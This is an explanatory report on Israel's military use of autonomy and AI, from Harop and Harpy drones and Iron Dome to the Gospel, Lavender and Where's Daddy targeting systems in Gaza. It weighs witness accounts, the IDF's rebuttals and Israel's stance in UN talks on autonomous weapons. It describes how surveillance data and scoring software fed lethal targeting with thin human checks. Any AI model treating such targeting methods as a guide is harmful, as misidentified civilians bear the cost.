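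Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in April 2016. Armenian officials said one hit a bus and killed seven volunteers. A bus emits no radar signal, so an operator almost certainly chose it using the weapon's camera. Azerbaijan used Harops on a larger scale in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

It is unclear whether India used Israeli weapons autonomously in its fighting with Pakistan in May 2025. On 8 May Pakistan's military said that it had brought down 25 Indian Harops over cities including Lahore and Karachi, and that one attack near Lahore had wounded four soldiers. India said it had struck air-defence radars at several places and knocked out a system at Lahore. Its statement did not name the weapon, though Indian press reports mentioned both Harops and Harpys. A Harop can find only radars without its operator, but an operator can also attack them using the camera. Neither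 government has said which mode India used. If India did fire Harpys, the case for an autonomous attack would be stronger, because a Harpy can only attack autonomously.

### Iron Dome and the wars with Iran

Rafael, another state-owned company, developed Iron Dome to stop short-range rockets. The system has been in service since 2011. Its radar detects a launch and tracks the rocket, and a computer uses the track to predict where the rocket will land and checks that point against a map of protected areas. If the rocket is heading for open ground, the battery does not fire, which saves interceptors that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Otherwise the computer plans an interception and a launcher fires a missile, which steers towards the rocket and explodes beside it.

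In Sderot, a town about a kilometre from Gaza, residents have roughly 15 seconds to reach shelter once the siren sounds. Suppose that when it sounds, a rocket is 650 metres up, climbing at 30 metres per second and moving towards the town at 200 metres per second. Ignoring air resistance, it lands after *t* seconds, where 650 + 30*t* − 4.9*t*² = 0. This gives about 15 seconds, during which the rocket travels another 3,000 metres. If the radar's estimate of its forward speed is off by 5 metres per second, the predicted impact point is off by 75 metres, enough to place it in a field instead of a street. Tracking the rocket for longer would reduce the error but leave less time to respond.

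If the interceptor needs seven seconds to reach the rocket and must meet it three seconds before impact, five seconds remain to refine the track, choose a launcher and approve the shot. If ten rockets arrive together, an operator who checks them all has half a second for each.

Public accounts differ on whether a soldier has to approve every launch or only supervises a battery that can fire by itself. The difference matters less near Gaza, where a soldier who approves a shot in half a second is relying on the computer. Commanders have more influence beforehand, when they decide which areas to protect and how much autonomy to give the system.

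A ballistic missile from Iran takes around 12 minutes to reach Israel. Israel's main defence against such missiles is the Arrow system, whose longest-range interceptor works above the atmosphere. In June 2025 Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles in 12 days, and Israel's Defense Ministry said Israel had intercepted 86% of those it tried to stop. The Wall Street Journal reported during the war that Arrow interceptors were running low. Software can calculate which missiles threaten a city, but when interceptors are short, commanders have minutes to decide how many to fire at each one.

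Cluster warheads made the calculation harder, because a single predicted impact point is of little use once the warhead has opened, so defenders have to hit the missile before it opens. The IDF said in June 2025 that one Iranian warhead had opened about seven kilometres up and scattered some 20 bomblets over a radius of eight kilometres. Iran used such warheads much more widely in the 2026 war. Both wars showed that automated tracking and interception can work at scale against ballistic missiles, but also that it has limits. They showed little about how much of the work people did, because Israel has not published how often crews approved launches by hand or overrode the software.

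Even campaigners for a treaty object less to this kind of automation. Human Rights Watch (2024), which wants a ban on weapons that target people, notes that older autonomous systems were limited in their targets, operating time, area and surroundings. Iron Dome fits that description because it fires at objects in flight over territory Israel is defending, and a person could hardly do its job fast enough. A mistaken launch usually wastes a missile, although falling debris can hurt people, while a mistaken attack on a person is likely to kill. Recognising a lawful human target is also much harder than recognising a rocket, because a fighter who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected, and a sensor may not detect the change.

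The Harpy falls between these cases. Like Iron Dome, it attacks equipment, but it does so over a wide area of enemy territory, where people are likely to be near the target.

### Guns that aim and guns that fire

Rafael's Sentry Tech stations are machine guns in armoured turrets along the Gaza fence. The system automatically detects movement with cameras and other sensors, and can turn the turret towards it. A soldier in a control room, often several kilometres away, looks at the video and decides whether the person is a target and whether to shoot.

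Defense News reported in 2007 that army planners envisaged a fully automatic loop from detection to firing, but that commanders wanted to keep a person in it, at least at first. No public evidence shows that the army ever removed the operator. The guns' poor performance on 7 October 2023 suggests that it had not. Hamas used drones to bomb the guns and the communications towers that connected them to their operators, and the guns did little to stop the attack.

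Smart Shooter, an Israeli company, makes a sight called SMASH that fits on an ordinary rifle. The soldier marks a target on the display, and image-processing software follows it and calculates where to aim. When the soldier squeezes the trigger, the software delays the shot by up to a second or two, until the barrel is lined up for a hit. Foreign armies have bought the sight mainly to shoot down small drones.

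In September 2022 Haaretz reported that the army had mounted a remote-controlled Smart Shooter system above a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron. It could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. The army said it was testing the system for dispersing crowds and would not use live ammunition with it. Residents and activists feared a malfunction and objected to the army testing the system on them. The system can track a person automatically, but the company says an operator selects the target and decides to fire. Some accounts call it an "AI gun" that shoots Palestinians by itself, which goes beyond the evidence. Another complaint, that distance makes force easier to use, does not depend on autonomy and applies equally to Sentry Tech.

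### Drone swarms and the new administration

New Scientist reported in June 2021 that Israel had used the first AI-guided drone swarm in combat, during the fighting in Gaza that May. Israeli press reports in July added that a paratroop company had flown more than 30 such missions. The drones searched for rocket launchers and their crews, shared what they found, and passed the locations to soldiers, who attacked with guided mortar shells and other weapons.

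Strictly speaking, a swarm is a group of drones that divide the work among themselves, so that if one fails, another covers its area. The reports support the claim that software coordinated the search, but they give few technical details, and nobody outside the army has examined the system. They do not show that the drones chose people to kill, and the drones they describe were closer to scouts than to the Harpy, which can attack without a human choosing the target.

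The Defense Ministry has since made autonomy an official priority. In January 2025 it announced an AI and Autonomy Administration within its research directorate, which it said was its first new administration in more than two decades. The administration develops and buys AI and autonomous systems for land, sea and air forces. Officials described a future battlefield where soldiers would fight alongside autonomous machines. These statements are good evidence of what the ministry intends to buy, but they don't establish that any Israeli ground robot or drone can reliably tell a fighter from a civilian.

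### Israel's case against a treaty

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which countries add protocols on particular arms. Liran Antebi, an Israeli security researcher, wrote in *The International Process to Limit Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018) that weapons able to kill without human intervention were increasingly widespread.

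Israel opposes a new protocol on autonomous weapons. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it argued that the law of armed conflict already applies in full to these weapons and is sufficient. It objected to judging a weapon by its capabilities without considering where and how an army intends to use it. A Harpy, for example, endangers fewer civilians over an empty desert than over a city. Israel also argued that autonomous weapons can improve compliance with the law.

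Israel's most contested position on autonomous weapons is that no rule of international law requires human control over them. It says control may help an army obey the law but is "not an end in and of itself", and it takes the same view of predictability and reliability.

Israel nonetheless says that people will always be involved. Segev (2019) argued in *Human Element in the use of lethal force*, a statement for the Israeli foreign ministry in Geneva, that people exercise judgment throughout a weapon's life, during research, programming, testing, legal review, planning and deployment. The person who decides to use the weapon is responsible for using it lawfully and must, where necessary, limit where or when it operates. On this view, a Harpy crew exercises judgment when it sets the search area and the signal library, even though no person chooses which radar the weapon attacks. In a later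 paper on military AI, Israel also supported a responsible chain of human command and noted that it had endorsed the voluntary American-led declaration on the subject.

Supporters of a treaty reply that such judgment can come too early, because a commander may approve a search area at noon without knowing who will be there at three. Human Rights Watch reports that most supporters want to ban weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, ban any that target people, and regulate the rest. Such rules would probably allow Iron Dome, but it is less clear that they would allow the original Harpy. Supporters also warn of an arms race and a lower threshold for going to war. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, objects on moral grounds. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) quotes him calling the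 autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross".

Much of the disagreement is about foreseeability. Israel can name a responsible person for every attack, which answers the objection that nobody would be accountable. But it is hard to hold someone responsible for a result they could not have foreseen, and Israel does not want a separate rule requiring foreseeability. Its strongest argument is that under existing law, results are judged in context, and a careful crew with a Harpy may do less harm than a careless pilot. The argument is weaker for weapons that attack people, because whether a person is a lawful target can change in seconds.

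Israel also wants the talks to stay limited to "lethal" autonomous weapons. That wording could exclude a future automatic version of the Hebron installation, because it fires tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. Removing the word "lethal" would still leave out decision-support software, such as the Gospel and Lavender systems that the army has used in Gaza. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) treats Israel's use of AI in Gaza as "military AI more broadly" and cites Ukraine as its example of autonomous weapons on the battlefield.

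### From abstaining to voting no

The UN General Assembly cannot impose a treaty, but its annual resolutions show how far states want to go in regulating autonomous weapons. Israel abstained on the first, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), according to the voting record, and on its successor, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). It then began voting against the resolutions.

| Vote | Main request | For | Against | Abstained | Israel |
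|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General | 152 | 4 | 11 | Abstained |
| December 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained |
| December 2025 | Finish the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
| October 2026 (committee) | Advance to negotiations | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The 2025 figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The 2026 figures come from Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) and are for a vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes before the full Assembly does.

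The prospect of negotiations is a more likely reason for Israel's later votes than its 2024 complaint that initiatives outside the CCW would duplicate the CCW's work. That complaint cannot fully explain the votes, because the 2025 and 2026 resolutions asked the CCW itself to move forward. Israel's change also coincided with that of the United States, which voted for the 2023 resolution and against the 2025 one. Israel also changed its position on military AI in general. It supported a resolution on the subject in 2024, but a year later it was one of five states to oppose the next one, which only arranged informal exchanges in Geneva.

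### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that every other country accepts. Human Rights Watch names Israel, India, Russia and the United States as the states that have repeatedly used this rule to prevent treaty negotiations.

Pressure for negotiations grew during 2026. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states ready to negotiate from the experts' draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Løvold reported that in October the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

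The review conference ended in a compromise in the early hours of 21 November. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired it, announced a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate lethal autonomous weapons and called this a significant step. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) includes that announcement and a press account saying that nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding ban and that the United States was among those opposed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les robots* (2026) reported that the drafting would take two years.

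The word "instrument" could mean either a protocol or voluntary guidelines, which probably explains how the conference reached agreement. Israel, a party to the CCW, had voted against negotiations three weeks earlier but did not block this mandate. It can still block the resulting text. Any protocol would bind only the states that join it.

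## AI-assisted selection of targets in Gaza

The dispute over AI targeting in Gaza centres on two systems, Gospel and Lavender, and on how much people check before they approve a strike. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender reportedly rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, though the IDF calls it a database that assists analysts. Neither system fires weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2024), which thinks both endanger civilians, accepts that they are not autonomous weapons.

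### The "human bottleneck"

In *The Human-Machine Team*, published in 2021 under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S., Yossi Sariel of Unit 8200 proposed a machine that could process huge amounts of data during a war and produce thousands of potential targets. *'Lavender'*, a 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, quotes Sariel describing a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. The IDF defends its tools as help with finding targets, but Sariel also wanted to speed up approval.

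The army had a directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts building a "bank" of targets before any war began, according to *Israel’s Targeting AI*, an analysis from RUSI, a British defence think tank. The army first used Gospel operationally in Gaza in 2021. Fire Factory, a system for planning air strikes quickly, was first used in combat in the same fighting, according to IEMed (2025). Israeli officials called the 2021 fighting the first "artificial intelligence war", as Defense News reported in *Israel pushes military digital transformation in the age of ‘artificial intelligence war’*. The slogan is good evidence that the army used such tools, but it doesn't show how many targets they supplied.

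Demand for targets rose sharply in October 2023. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) retells a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, and Netanyahu asked why the army had not struck 5,000. Halevi answered that it did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. The daily average was about 430, compared with fewer than 150 in 2014.

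Looser rules and heavier bombing could explain part of the increase, but the army credited AI at the time. In December 2023 it said it was using Gospel to select many targets in real time, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

### From surveillance data to a strike

| Step | What witnesses and investigators report | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Mass surveillance, including hacked phones | Confirms combining many intelligence sources; its published replies do not mention hacked phones |
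| Recommending a building | Gospel produces lists of targets | Confirms that Gospel makes suggestions; denies that it selects targets |
| Rating a person | Lavender scores residents of Gaza | Confirms a database; its published replies do not mention scores |
| Human check | Sometimes about 20 seconds | Disputes this; says an analyst examines the evidence and an officer approves it |
| Finding the person | Where's Daddy signals an arrival at home | Its published replies do not mention the system |
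| Estimating civilian harm | Fixed allowances by the target's rank | Confirms the estimates; denies automatic allowances |
| Approval and strike | Officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" | Disputes this; says a commander decides on each strike |

In a paper on data technologies, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says its sources include satellite images, intercepted communications, informants and captured documents. It says Gospel combines such data and suggests objects that are more likely to have a military link. An analyst must then independently examine the basis for the suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. Human Rights Watch, drawing on press reports, says Gospel's lists also include the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", which are civilian structures attacked to shock the public into putting pressure on Hamas.

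In February 2023 Unit 8200's head of AI and data science gave a presentation on a tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a system built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning. The software starts with people the army already considers members of an armed group, and a much larger population whose status is unknown. It learns which traits set these people apart from the larger population, then looks for those traits in everyone else.

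In the textbook version, the software estimates *s*, the probability that a person with given traits is on the list of known members. If the list holds a random fraction *c* of all members, the probability that the person is a member is *s*/*c*. For example, if *s* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.25, the probability of membership is 0.8. But an army's list is unlikely to be a random sample. If it mostly contains commanders who phone many people, the software will give high ratings to others who phone many people, including some civilians.

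Sariel's book suggests looking for traits such as sharing a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones or addresses, though displaced families also change phones and addresses. According to Responsible Statecraft, Lavender's scores ran from 1 to 100, and Human Rights Watch says officers set the threshold for marking someone as a target. The IDF says Lavender "organizes and cross-references" existing intelligence and is not a list of confirmed operatives. This does not rule out the reported ratings, because a database can include scores.

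Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war, officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to examine the raw intelligence. One said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that it was a man. The IDF says its regulations forbid relying on Lavender alone. Both accounts could be true, since the IDF is describing its rules and the officers described practice over a few weeks, but they conflict if the sweeping approval was itself an order. Publishing the orders in force that October would largely settle whether it was.

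Where's Daddy reportedly tracked the phones of people already marked as targets and alerted an officer when a target entered the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details. +972 reported that the software could follow thousands of people at once, according to a commentary by NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that officers in the 2026 documentary *NAZA* said the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, were enough to trigger a strike. A phone's location does not reliably show where its owner is, because people lend, lose and replace phones.

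The collateral damage estimate, which the army abbreviates in Hebrew as NAZA, is the number of civilians a strike is expected to harm. Early in the war the army tracked more than a million phones to monitor how many people had left each of 620 blocks of Gaza. Human Rights Watch found apparently related data on an army website, where it seems to have been posted by mistake. The population figures in the data matched a ten-year-old census. If 40 people lived in a building and 80% of the area's phones had disappeared from the network, an estimate based on phones would put eight people inside. But if half the missing phones had flat batteries, the true number would be 24. Flat batteries were common because Israel had cut Gaza's power lines.

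A military official described the later steps in i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026). After an analyst assembles the intelligence, a separate intelligence officer verifies it. Planners then choose the weapon and timing, lawyers review the plan, and a commander weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. The army checks again just before the strike and reviews the results afterwards. This process is more substantial than critics often acknowledge, but only the analyst and the verifying officer have the main task of establishing who the target is. A lawyer can find a strike on a supposed Hamas fighter proportionate without discovering that the man is not a fighter.

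### The witnesses and their numbers

Abraham's report relied on six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) reported much the same, but the two reports are not independent because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). An earlier +972 investigation, from November 2023, drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, according to CounterVortex's *Israel uses AI to expand Gaza targeting*.

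*NAZA*, a film Abraham directed with Rachel Szor and The Guardian co-produced, has the most witnesses of the investigations. Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. They had already published some of the testimony in their earlier reports, so adding up the witnesses from each investigation would count some people twice. All 24 are anonymous, and the IDF says nobody can verify whether they served in the army. The soldiers' fear of retaliation is reasonable, since Netanyahu has called for an investigation of the film's participants.

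Other large newspapers have supported parts of this account. A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, reported that an officer must sign off on the recommendations of the army's data systems. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, senior officers disagreed about the quality of AI-derived intelligence and whether the recommendations received enough scrutiny. Their disagreement shows that the concern existed inside the army, but does not confirm the 20-second checks. In December 2024 The New York Times, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilian lives each.

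According to Abraham's sources, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people at one stage and made errors in about 10% of cases. These figures imply that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. At 20 seconds each, checking all 37,000 would take about 206 hours, or under three days for ten officers working eight-hour shifts. Checking only whether a target was male would catch women marked by mistake, but not men.

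Neither 37,000 nor 3,700 is a count of deaths. The army did not necessarily attack everyone Lavender marked, and some of those it attacked survived or were not at home. Strikes also killed relatives and neighbours whom no system had marked. The 206 hours are also hypothetical, because they extend one officer's usual practice to the whole list. No one has published how the army measured the 10% error rate, which reportedly included people with a loose connection to an armed group. According to Screen Daily, the film gives 15% as the acceptable error rate, but it is unclear whether that figure refers to Lavender.

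### The IDF's rebuttal

On 1 October 2026 the IDF responded to the film in seven points, quoted in full by Ben Kimon (2026) in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. It said that AI "has never independently selected targets" and that only authorised intelligence officers identify them. This does not fully answer Abraham's allegation, because his sources said that people approved the targets but treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision". An officer could treat every name on a list that way without the software ever selecting a target independently.

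A person in the film says that the army allowed 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior operative and 200 for a senior commander. The IDF denies such quotas more directly, saying its directives have never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. The official who spoke to i24NEWS suggested that the witness had confused permission with an authorisation threshold, above which a more senior officer must approve the strike. IDF sources similarly told The Jerusalem Post, in *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, that a formula for acceptable harm never meant automatic approval.

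This explanation fits the order that The New York Times described and is probably at least partly right. But a threshold can work like an allowance if officers approve nearly every strike below it. The IDF has not released the number of such strikes that officers rejected, which would show whether this happened.

The film's highest figure for expected civilian deaths in a single strike is 500, a number Abraham repeated to Reuters. The IDF says it never planned, approved or carried out a strike expected to kill anything near that many, a claim that a single authentic planning document could disprove.

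The IDF also argues that the witnesses worked in early intelligence stages and were guessing about the later ones. According to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026), the Guardian replies that some took part in several stages, including final approval, and that it checked their testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources. The military official who criticised the film in September had not seen all of it, but the IDF complains that the filmmakers refused to give it details of the incidents, which made it harder to respond specifically.

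### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The principle of distinction requires an army to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The IDF's procedure allows strikes on members of an organised armed group and on people who take a direct part in hostilities. A rating for "affiliation" could cover far more people, such as relatives or clerks, depending on whose data the army used to train the system. An error rate of 10% does not by itself show a violation, because the law sets no maximum error rate and human analysts also make mistakes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that the army corrected the model while using it, which is a more practical concern.

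The legal duty of precaution includes verifying the target as far as is feasible. The law sets no minimum review time, and 20 seconds could be enough for a final look at a file that others have already verified. It would not be enough if Lavender's rating were the main evidence and the officer checked only the target's sex. Signing an approval makes somebody responsible for the decision, much as Israel argues about autonomous weapons at the UN, but it does not verify the target.

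More thorough checks were probably feasible. Spending ten minutes checking each of 37,000 people would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly eight working days for 100 analysts. A strike on a junior operative who went home every night could usually have waited that long, though some targets were more urgent.

The duty of precaution also covers the time and place of an attack. The law allows an army to attack a fighter at home, as Human Rights Watch acknowledges, but the army must take feasible steps to spare the family. An officer told Abraham that the IDF bombed operatives at home "as a first option" because they were easier to find there. That is a weak defence if the army could have struck the same man elsewhere with little extra difficulty. Defenders can reply that Hamas fighters hide in tunnels and among civilians, so home may be the only place where the army can find them. This is a good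 argument for some strikes, but defenders have to make it for each one.

Zlochin (2026) gives the defenders' best case on proportionality in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*. He argues that Western armies routinely estimate collateral damage because the law obliges them to, and that an army indifferent to civilians would have little reason to bother. Sarit Zehavi, a reserve officer who helped develop the IDF's process, told him that its purpose was to reduce harm by changing weapons, issuing warnings or cancelling strikes. An expert in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* gives the example of attacking a building from the side that faces open ground. The newspaper also reported that the air force had diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared.

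Abraham and Szor conclude the opposite from the same estimates, arguing that the army knew how many civilians it would kill and meant to kill them. An army can foresee civilian deaths without intending them, and the law tolerates some foreseen deaths. But an army that wrote down an estimate of 20 cannot later call those deaths unforeseeable. Making an estimate does not itself show restraint. A commander who expects 15 civilian deaths might wait until the target leaves home, which would show restraint, or might accept the deaths and bomb the house.

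Ben Daniel's essay makes the critics' strongest argument, which applies even if the software makes no mistakes. Each attack is judged separately under the law, even though AI supplies thousands of targets. If commanders approved 1,000 strikes on junior operatives, each expected to kill five civilians, every strike might pass review without anyone having to decide whether killing 5,000 civilians was justified. More accurate software would not solve this, and might make it worse by giving commanders more strikes they could defend.

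Defenders can fairly answer that the military advantage also adds up, since killing 1,000 fighters weakens Hamas far more than killing one. Weighing that advantage against the civilian harm requires figures for both, and the IDF has not said how many civilians and fighters died in the disputed strikes. Gaza's health authorities count more than 73,000 Palestinian deaths in the whole war, but that total does not show how many people died in AI-assisted strikes.

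AI plausibly made it quicker to find a reason for each strike in Gaza, but leaders still decided how many strikes to order and how much civilian harm to accept. Ben Daniel overstates AI's role in claiming that killing on this scale was impossible without it. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* compares the destruction with that of the Blitz and the Vietnam War, which militaries caused without AI.

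### Lebanon and Iran

Israel has also used AI-assisted intelligence against Hezbollah in Lebanon. Bulos's *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* describes the killing of Ahmad Turmus, a 62-year-old liaison between Hezbollah and the residents of a border village, during a ceasefire in February 2026. An Israeli officer phoned Turmus while he was visiting family and asked whether he wanted to die alone or with those around him. Turmus chose to die alone and drove off, and two missiles hit his car within 30 seconds.

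Israel acknowledged the strike and said Turmus was working on military and financial matters to rebuild Hezbollah. His family said he was a former fighter who now did administrative work. If they are right, he may not have been a lawful target, even if the army tracked him accurately. The call probably saved his relatives, which shows that the army can separate a target from his family when it chooses. The account of an algorithm selecting him comes from outside experts, including an anonymous AI specialist. Bulos could not establish why the army moved Turmus from surveillance to the kill list.

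There is less evidence of AI-assisted target selection in Iran. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the IDF's Matzpen software unit, said that headquarters, pilots and ground troops in the 2026 campaign against Iran and Hezbollah all worked from the same system and data. His account confirms that the IDF used AI and shared data extensively, but not that Gospel or Lavender proposed targets in Iran.
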